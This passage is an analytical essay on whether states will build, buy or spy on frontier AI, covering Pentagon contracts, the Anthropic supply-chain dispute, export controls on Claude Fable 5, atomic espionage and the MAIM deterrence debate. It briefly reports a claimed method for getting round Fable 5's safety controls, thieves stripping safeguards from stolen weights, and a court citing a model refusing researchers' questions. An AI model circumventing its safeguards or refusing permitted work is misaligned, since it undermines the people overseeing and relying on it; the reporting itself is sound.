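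Epoch also concludes that a unified national project could greatly speed up AI progress. This is a good economic argument for governments to build AI themselves, because a single project could pool chips that rival companies now use separately, sometimes for nearly the same experiments. But the government would have to obtain those chips from the companies, and it would give up the competition between them that makes buying attractive.

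Thierer thinks competition also produces knowledge officials could not get any other way. In his R Street Institute commentary, he describes markets as a process of discovery in which firms try different ideas and find out which ones work. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop.

He objects to outright government ownership and to "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing. He therefore opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the large AI companies and the Trump administration's talks about acquiring shares. Where AI causes real problems, he would rather use broad taxes or regulations that apply generally.

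Thierer argues about what governments should do. His argument helps predict what they will do only if officials agree with him or suffer for ignoring him. Trump's interest in buying shares suggests that officials do not entirely agree. But a government with a small stake and no say over training would still leave companies to build AI, so the prediction could come true through a policy that Thierer dislikes.

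### What the US government has funded and bought

The Genesis Mission is mainly a science programme, and officials have announced no plan to use it to train a frontier general-purpose model. The White House has likened it to the Manhattan Project, but it is better evidence that the government wants to fund and steer research than that it wants to build AGI itself. Those who expect a takeover can reply that Genesis is giving the Department of Energy data, computing capacity and experience, and that Harris and Harris would place a national AGI project in that department. Genesis would make such a project easier to start. But the department ran supercomputers for decades without trying to build AGI, so adding more of them would be weak evidence that its aim has changed.

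The Pentagon's contracts of July 2025 come closer to development work. The four companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for warfare, logistics, military intelligence and decision-making. The Intercept, the news site Biddle writes for, had to sue for more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted. All four agreements include a two-way exchange of information. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

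*Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of 1 May 2026 from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), lists eight companies that will put their AI on classified military networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. Officials named seven that morning and added Oracle later in the day, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. The agreements allow "lawful operational use". The department did not disclose prices. It said it wanted to avoid dependence on any one vendor, and that American leadership in AI depended on "a thriving domestic ecosystem of capable model developers". A department planning to absorb the industry would have little reason to make that commitment, except perhaps to keep companies cooperative in the meantime.

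The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, also runs on commercial models. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, according to the War Department. At the end of August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the platform, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The department said in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Yet in September one official told Vincent that users could not build agents on the platform. The official paid for a private Claude subscription and could finish in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's experience, but it is what one would expect from a department that buys AI and does not always get the best available.

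People who expect a takeover can point out that Aschenbrenner predicted ties like those between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin, so close contracts fit his view as well as Tabarrok's. The contracts would support Aschenbrenner's view over Tabarrok's if they let officials choose training runs or decide when to stop them. The documents Biddle obtained describe tools for military work, though the redactions could hide other terms.

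AI Forge, a research programme, is the plainest example of steering. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced it on 1 June in *AI Forge* (2026). DARPA runs the programme with the National Science Foundation and works closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. Universities will lead the projects, using frontier companies' models and computing power. The research problems include how to explain a model's decisions, keep an AI agent inside a sealed test environment, and make models withstand deliberate attack.

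In January 2026, the programme's planners met eight frontier companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on these problems. The planners believe companies neglect them because they offer no immediate commercial return. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's research guide, says the work will complement commercial research without duplicating it, and states a hope of steering the wider AI community towards national security needs. The programme gives officials no authority over what companies train. Someone who fears a takeover could see it as the state learning to control models it does not yet own, though a careful customer would want the same knowledge.

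### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike a power company supplying an army base, Anthropic wanted limits on how its product was used, specifically for surveillance and autonomous weapons, written into the contract. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent* (2026) quotes Michael, who complained in March that the military depended on a provider "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation".

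On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed his department to bar the company's products from military contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that one law covers the risk that an adversary will compromise a security system, while the other covers the risk that "any person" will. On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down the designation under the first law. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

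On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence that persuaded the majority was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation, even if its developer meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

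The Pentagon responded by changing suppliers. In September, Michael told Vincent that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said that troops using Maven, a military AI system supplied by the software company Palantir, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael was not a neutral judge, because he had helped to drop Anthropic. But the move supports Tabarrok's view, since the Pentagon had relied on a single model and could still replace it within months without building its own.

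The second ruling also gives some support to those who expect a takeover. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions hinder it. Other developers have seen what happened to Anthropic and may accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

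This is steering by threat, but the surviving designation gives officials no say over what Anthropic trains, and the company can still sell to everyone else. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) reports that on 1 May, Michael still considered the company a risk but called its Mythos model, which has advanced hacking abilities, a "separate national security moment". The government wanted access to the model and did not try to seize the company.

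### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government went further on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality.

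*Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the government acted because it believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safety controls. Anthropic said that officials had described only one narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could do the same, and that no frontier developer could release anything new if the government applied this standard to everyone. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, and its account is hard to check because the order did not explain the government's concern in detail.

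A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Access to the models began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

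This case gives the most support of any here to those who expect a takeover. For about 18 days, officials in effect decided whether anyone could use a frontier model, and they needed no new law to do so. If they decided every release this way and also began to approve training runs, the result could be a state AGI programme. The Hindustan Times opinion column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* says that the executive branch has been reviewing proposed releases since June. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures, while members of Congress complained that its strategy was improvised. The voluntary White House accord of September continued this cooperation.

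However, the government acted as a regulator, though a heavy-handed one. It returned Fable 5 to the market, where foreigners could use it again, and it had not told Anthropic what to train next or kept the model for itself.

The two views could both be right, but about different models. Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, a column from July, predicts that work on the most powerful systems will increasingly need the state's permission, or come entirely under national security control, while weaker systems transform the everyday economy. In that case, most agencies would keep buying AI even if the state controlled the models closest to AGI.

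Buying AI also depends on someone else paying to develop it. The September column in Hindustan Times warns that investors will stop funding American research if companies cannot sell the results, or if free Chinese models undercut their prices. If that happens, it predicts, "the national security state will likely engulf top-tier AI". Heavy steering could contribute to this, because each time officials keep a strong model off the market, they reduce the revenue that persuades investors to fund the next one. A government that did this often enough might have to fund frontier AI itself or do without it.

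## The view that intelligence agencies will watch and copy

Some people expect intelligence agencies to monitor AI researchers and copy the best systems, so their governments may not need to develop their own. Universities and companies would pay for the experiments, including the failures, and the agencies would learn which ones worked. Others expect agencies to watch rival projects closely enough to disable any that get too far ahead.

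### Reading everything and publishing nothing

In 2018, Alexei Turchin, who studies threats to human survival, thought AI was most likely to give one state a decisive advantage if a secret agency of a nuclear power developed it. He named the NSA and the Chinese government as the leading candidates. Such an agency could read and copy everything that academics and companies published, but no law would oblige it to publish its own work. Turchin concluded that it would always be ahead of public knowledge, and added that governments had used the same advantage in cryptography.

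He was writing about narrow AI, which outperforms people at particular tasks such as sifting intercepted messages, because he assumed nobody could make a self-improving superintelligence safe. His historical example was the machine Alan Turing designed to break Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Because Germany kept using Enigma, the British could infer that it probably had no such machine. If it had, it would have switched to stronger codes. An agency that eavesdrops on its rivals can therefore learn roughly how far ahead of them it is.

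A commenter who said he had worked in cryptography replied that the NSA's history didn't fit this view. He said its mathematicians had mostly ignored academic research because they considered it far behind their own. A few followed it, mainly to learn which of the agency's secrets had become public. Turchin then asked whether the NSA was equally far ahead in AI. If it was, he argued, it should be close to AGI, and if it wasn't, he wanted to know why it had missed the opportunity. The commenter saw no reason to think it was ahead, because the agency's business was intercepted communications and it recruited pure mathematicians rather than the engineers and programmers who build AI. He acknowledged that this might have changed in the previous five years.

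The anonymous commenter's recollection can't be verified, but his reply exposes a gap in Turchin's argument. Reading public research only brings an agency level with the public. To get ahead, it must make discoveries of its own, and a company that reads the same papers and keeps its own discoveries secret has the same advantage. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that by 2024 the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, and nearly all progress at the frontier was happening inside them. An agency that only reads papers will therefore fall behind the companies. To keep up, it has to steal their discoveries or persuade them to share.

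### What a thief can do with each kind of information

An agency can get published ideas for free, but so can its rivals. These ideas are useful to a state that already employs people who can turn a paper into a working system.

Unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model on the same chips are worth more. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms make a given amount of training compute about three times as productive each year. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years of secret methods would gain about as much as from having ten times as many chips. He thought an employee could give away many of these secrets in a short conversation, but also that only dozens of people at a laboratory needed to know the details of any one breakthrough, so companies could vet and monitor them. Researchers at RAND also consider methods harder to protect than weights, because the knowledge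 is spread among many people and places, but they don't think the problem is hopeless.

Stolen methods help a state that is already building AI to work faster, but they do little for one that hopes to avoid building it. They also matter less if progress comes mainly from larger training runs, because a state that is behind would then lack chips more than ideas.

Stealing a model's weights saves the thief the cost of training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the company keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief can also train the model further and remove its safeguards. But nobody can learn how to train the next model from the stolen weights, so when the company finishes a better one, the thief has to break in again, and by then the company may have improved its security.

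The exception would be a model that could do AI research by itself. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 without the method for making it would do little for China. His worst fear was that China would steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, because a state that had been far behind could then run thousands of copies and have them develop the next model. The stolen weights would then supply research skill, which the weights of current models do not. A model that only made human researchers faster would be less valuable to steal, and would mostly help a state that already had good researchers.

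Tacit skill is what experienced people know but cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described how doctoral students acquire this "taste" by watching their supervisors react to many ideas. A spy cannot photograph this skill, but a state can hire people who have it, and Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese laboratory offering one of them $100 million. A state could also place its own researchers in a leading laboratory for a few years and then bring them home, though the Soviet Union did not fully trust some of the atomic spies it brought back, and so got less use out of them.

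### What the Soviet Union gained from atomic spies

Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, yet they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The two most important were Klaus Fuchs, a German communist and physicist who had fled to Britain, and Ted Hall, who volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1944, aged 19. Each gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. They also reported on ways to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. Russell McNutt supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and David Greenglass handed over part of a bomb's trigger. Alan Nunn May gave the Soviets information about a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of uranium-235.

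The plutonium design was especially valuable because the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's good uranium ore. The Soviet Union could make plutonium from the poorer ore it had, but would have needed more time and money to separate enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb. Matching reports from two sources also made it less likely that the Americans had planted a false design. This mattered to the heads of the Soviet project, who had reason to fear execution if their first test failed.

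The Soviets also learned a lot from open sources. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet engineers used as a checklist of problems to solve. Spies filled in some of what the Americans had left out. Turchin's method worked to that extent, but the Soviet Union used what it learned to build a bomb.

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimates that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean the spies saved it two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin is less sure that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he thinks the spies spared them a great deal of uncertainty. Some saving seems likely,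 since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but Holloway's figure is an informed guess.

Saving even a little time can matter. Historians of Soviet espionage think Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, after refusing in 1948, partly because he now had the bomb.

However many years the spying saved, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plants and staff them with many thousands of workers. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could make good use of the stolen information because they were already so advanced. They had done serious work on chain reactions before the war. A country without a state nuclear programme would have gained little from the same 10,000 pages.

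Model weights are the main reason to expect AI to be different from nuclear weapons. A state with a copy of the weights needs only enough computers to run the model, while one with a bomb design still needs factories. Aschenbrenner compares the theft of weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. Unpublished methods are more like the bomb design, because a state that obtained them would still have to build its own model.

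Spying also helps states that are behind more than those in front. American agencies may learn useful things from foreign laboratories, but they cannot get AGI by copying those laboratories if American companies build it first. Copying makes more sense for China, or for a smaller power that could never afford to compete. Even for these states, the copy would come after the original, which may be too late if a short lead proves decisive.

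### How well developers can protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. Level 3 should hold off criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 5 should have a plausible chance of stopping the world's best state hackers when stealing the weights is their top priority.

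*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the models that companies use internally, puts frontier companies broadly at Level 3, which is not enough against a determined state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes more variation. Some developers have committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

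As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a closed model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, since a skilled thief might leave no trace and a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet. Harris and Harris's claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory could also still be true, because a spy can read a company's messages or copy its code without getting the weights. In 2023, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In early 2024, the US attorney general announced the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google.

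Companies have known for some time that their defences are inadequate. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any laboratory, rated itself 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He also quoted a security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if that were its highest priority, even after a crash security programme by the company. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%.

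Work on stronger protection has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for Level 5. The task force described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security officials. But the protections still have to be built, and some, such as secure facilities and hardware supply chains, would probably take years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security, and warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. For the next few years, then, an agency with enough money and patience would probably have a fair chance of stealing a frontier model.

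### Watching in order to disable

A state may also watch its rivals to make sure that none of them gets too far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Their argument runs as follows:

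1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of one could destroy them.
2. Rival states will understand this and watch one another's AI projects closely.
3. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence will sabotage the project before it succeeds.
4. Because every state expects this, none will dare to race for sole control.

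Sabotage could escalate from spying and covert interference with a training run to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The three say they are describing a situation that already follows from what states want and can do, and are not calling for attacks. To keep that situation stable, they propose that governments agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and eventually allow inspections.

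The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But MAIM depends on striking first rather than on retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They believe sabotage would work at present because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and the supply of AI chips is fragile.

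If they are right, an intelligence agency needs to know when a rival is close to AGI and have a way to stop that rival, but it does not need to build or copy AGI itself. The national project that Aschenbrenner expects would also become an obvious target.

Critics doubt that an agency could detect a rival's progress in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. An agency can also raise a false alarm. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Arnold adds that progress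 may come too fast to detect, that agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once, and that a government cannot easily tell whether a foreign spy has come to monitor its progress or to steal it.

David Abecassis objects for a different reason in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. He argues that deterrence needs a line that a state can recognise and that its rivals can see it cross. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the line, but Abecassis thinks that by then there may be no time to react. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis considers this circular, because without inspectors a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

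He also thinks sabotage would only delay a project, because developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, spying, hacking and bombing never halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

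In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a direct response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state could get decisively ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja report the pair's point that the United States and China are probably only months apart, and reply that automated research could make that gap overwhelming.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects AI to advance in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment would justify an attack. He also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues warned earlier that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their societies more resilient to AI-related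 threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also prefer resilience to an all-out race. Mazarr does not call for less monitoring, however, and expects intelligence about AI to become more important than reporting on foreign armed forces.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone calls it MAIM. They think automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also don't think a deterrent needs an exact threshold. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no state has taken down the American power grid.

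Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger comes mainly from the race. But vague threats work better when the forbidden act is easy to recognise, such as causing a power failure across the United States. A laboratory that let its AI systems do slightly more of the research each month might never give foreign analysts a clear signal. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore rely on inspections to make deterrence more precise over time, which means spying alone would not be enough.

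Better security would make the spies' job harder still. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that the stand-off is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's project and can sabotage it. A laboratory that reached Level 5 would keep out thieves, but also spies whose reports might have reassured their governments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the stand-off would become dangerously unstable. For this reason Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, but a government that fears theft has good reason to adopt such protections.

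### Where the three views part

The disagreement between people who expect governments to control AGI, to buy it, or to watch and copy it comes down to six points.

- A government that takes notice years before AGI has time to build it or take over a developer, while one that takes notice late is more likely to buy from companies or spy on them.
- Aschenbrenner treats the Manhattan Project as a model for what states do with decisive technologies, but Tabarrok treats it as an exception, so it matters how often governments have led the development of such technologies.
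- If China's government is building AGI itself, other governments have a stronger reason to do the same than if it is leaving the work to Chinese companies.
- A state that could hide an AGI programme could build without provoking sabotage, and its rivals could not safely rely on watching.
- Monitoring can take the place of building only if agencies can steal enough to keep up or see enough to intervene in time.
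- If a lead of a few months or years decides who holds power, states that buy or copy AGI may get it too late, but if such a lead changes little, they have less reason to build it themselves.

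## When governments take notice

A government must recognise that AGI may be coming before it can decide to build, buy or copy it. People were arguing about whether governments would recognise this before most officials had heard the term.

### The doubt that governments would notice

In 2011, the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, about whether one AI project could improve its own system so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely. In the online discussion around the debate, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Hanson's arguments did not cover a state that started with a large share of the world's research resources and could keep secrets well. By Shulman's account, Hanson's separate answer for states was that governments were too stupid to notice the technology early and recognize that it was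 about to transform the world, though Hanson may have put it more gently. Shulman thought the claim might be true but didn't see how anyone could be so confident of it.

Another participant pointed out that different parts of a government notice things at different times. Agencies such as the NSA and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence services, exist partly to spot new technologies, so their specialists would probably understand AI early. The participant was less sure that senior officers would take their own scientists seriously, or get approval from above if they did.

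By 2026, senior government officials were clearly paying attention to AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". Hanson was wrong if he meant that governments would overlook AI altogether, but he could still be right that they will not understand what AGI would change until it is too late to act.

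### When a crash programme becomes possible

A government that has noticed AGI also needs some reason to think its money would make a difference. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes the point at which it would, which the paper calls the runway. By then, researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, and a very large engineering project could achieve AGI within a few years.

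Before the runway, extra money does little to speed up progress, because a few exceptional people have to solve deep problems one after another. Levin and Maas give the example of nuclear physics in 1932. Even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew that the work would divide into enriching uranium, shaping explosives and other separate tasks. Once researchers have identified such tasks, thousands of people can work on them at the same time.

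The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks, equivalent to about $80 billion a year when Levin and Maas wrote. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build. Levin and Maas attribute the difference to strategic importance, and think AGI could attract funding on the scale of the two American projects once policymakers understand it.

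They also expect governments to change course suddenly. While no amount of money could produce AGI, a state loses little by cooperating with others on rules for AI. Once it concludes that enough money could produce AGI in a few years, it must assume that its rivals can reach the same conclusion. The states are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that nobody raced. A government might start a crash programme before it was sure the science was ready, for fear that another would start first.

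This depends on governments seeing a fairly sharp change. If the answer drifts from "no" to "possibly" over several years while experts disagree, officials may respond with a series of small steps. Levin and Maas also accept that there may be no runway, because a single unforeseen discovery could turn existing systems into AGI without giving governments any warning. They consider this unlikely, since comparable past projects all needed a large engineering effort.

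The early history of the atomic bomb fits their account. More than two years passed between Einstein's letter of August 1939 and the start of the full-scale effort, and the army took charge only in 1942, the year by which Levin and Maas think physicists had a clear roadmap. The delay also fits Aschenbrenner's explanation that officials did not listen. But in 1939 physicists had only just discovered fission and did not know how much uranium a bomb would need, so nobody could have drawn up a sensible budget.

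Both explanations are partly true, and they lead to different expectations about AI. If officials are not listening, a frightening event should get their attention. If they have no plan that money could complete, such an event will lead to inquiries and task forces, which is roughly how Washington has responded to the Hugging Face attack.

### The signs in 2026

Levin and Maas propose six kinds of evidence that the runway is near, and the evidence about money is now easy to see. One kind is progress that depends more on equipment, which a rich state can buy, than on rare talent. Another is a sudden, large increase in the funding that laboratories seek and attract. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and Levin and Maas took this as a sign that the runway was still some way off. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure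 in 2025, though not all of it for frontier AI. That is almost four times the $80 billion that the paper used as a guide to the cost of a national crash programme.

Quick feedback is another sign, because a project can only spend money to save time if it soon finds out whether an idea works. AI developers can test many ideas within hours, though a large training run still takes months. Michael remarked that the leading model changes every month, which would be hard to explain if developers learned slowly.

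The scientific signs are weaker. Levin and Maas look for a formula that relates computing power, data and training time to progress towards AGI. Developers can estimate how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but nobody can say how much computing power would produce a machine that does nearly all cognitive work. A roadmap would also need a goal as clear as a nuclear explosion or a moon landing, but AGI has no agreed test. A crash programme would be less risky if there were several promising approaches. Many companies are working on AI, but the leading ones train large models in broadly similar ways, so one obstacle could hold them all up.

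The last sign is governments' own behaviour. Levin and Maas would take notice if a state abruptly made its research policy more nationalistic or began to put money into companies without explaining why. The United States has done a little of both, with its order barring foreigners from two of Anthropic's models and its heavily redacted contracts with AI developers. But the Pentagon's four contracts of July 2025 are together worth at most 1% of the $80 billion benchmark.

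A state may therefore be closer to the runway than in 2020, but so are companies, and Levin and Maas did not foresee how much companies would spend. They define a crash programme very roughly as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. If a single company spent a quarter of the cloud companies' $300 billion, ten times its spending would be $750 billion a year, or nearly half of the US government's discretionary budget. For a state that wanted to race, taking over what companies have built would be far cheaper than outspending them.

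### New names

In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden told agencies to arrange voluntary tests of frontier models and to help protect AI developers from foreign spies. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but that did not by itself cancel the memorandum. The US-China commission's proposal of November 2024 went much further, but the commission was only an advisory body and could not create an office or a budget.

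The renaming order of 29 September 2026 uses the most ambitious language of any official document on the subject but changes very little. Hindustan Times explains it as an attempt to improve the public's view of AI. In one poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI, and 73% would oppose building a data centre in their community. The order could have legal effects later. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, it directs the president's science adviser to propose a new federal definition of the term and to consider changes to the existing legal definition of AI. Congress would have to enact any changes to the law.

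Officials are applying the new term "Super Intelligence" to ordinary technology. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Marine Corps told its personnel in October to use the term, and that its rules on security, privacy and purchasing stay the same. The Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts for laying out the systems inside a submarine.

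On 13 November, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, created in 2021, as the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was "to harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" and secure decisive military superiority. "Sovereign" could suggest that the government wants its own models, but Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) also reports that existing programmes and partnerships will continue, and describes the office's job as giving military personnel AI tools quickly and in large numbers. One of its main programmes is Palantir's Maven system.

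Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website lists only two leaders, fewer than earlier versions did. The Pentagon would not say who runs Maven. An anonymous source told her that several senior posts were empty, which suggests disorder more than a hidden AGI programme. Still, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the office takes on new work.

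### The accord and the task forces

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the renaming order. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

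Each company promises to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The internal teams, outside auditors and board committees for which the companies set dates in December also come from the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Companies will work out shared standards at regular meetings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

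*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is fair, though outside auditors may find problems that a company would have missed or kept quiet about. The accord also allows for the possibility that its measures will later become law. For now, companies still decide what to train and when to release it, so the accord takes the government no closer to a state AGI programme. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

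Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, on 4 October. Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice takes part from outside government. Hindustan Times does not list the energy secretary among the members, although Harris and Harris would put the Energy Department in charge of a national AGI project.

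The force has 120 days, until early 2027, to report to the president. Its subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and threats to banks, farms, and power and water supplies. It will also consider the harm that too much regulation could do. According to media reports of its charter, it may examine whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Financial Express reports that the force will not act as a research laboratory.

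Clayton's appointment could affect the monitoring of AI more than its development. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies have wanted a larger part in evaluating advanced models. With their director leading the force, they are well placed to get it. But Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force had no lasting strategy approved by Congress, and a later president could close it as easily as Trump opened it.

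The Justice Department announced its own task force, whose work is law enforcement, on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that two of the attorney general's subordinates, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, will lead it.

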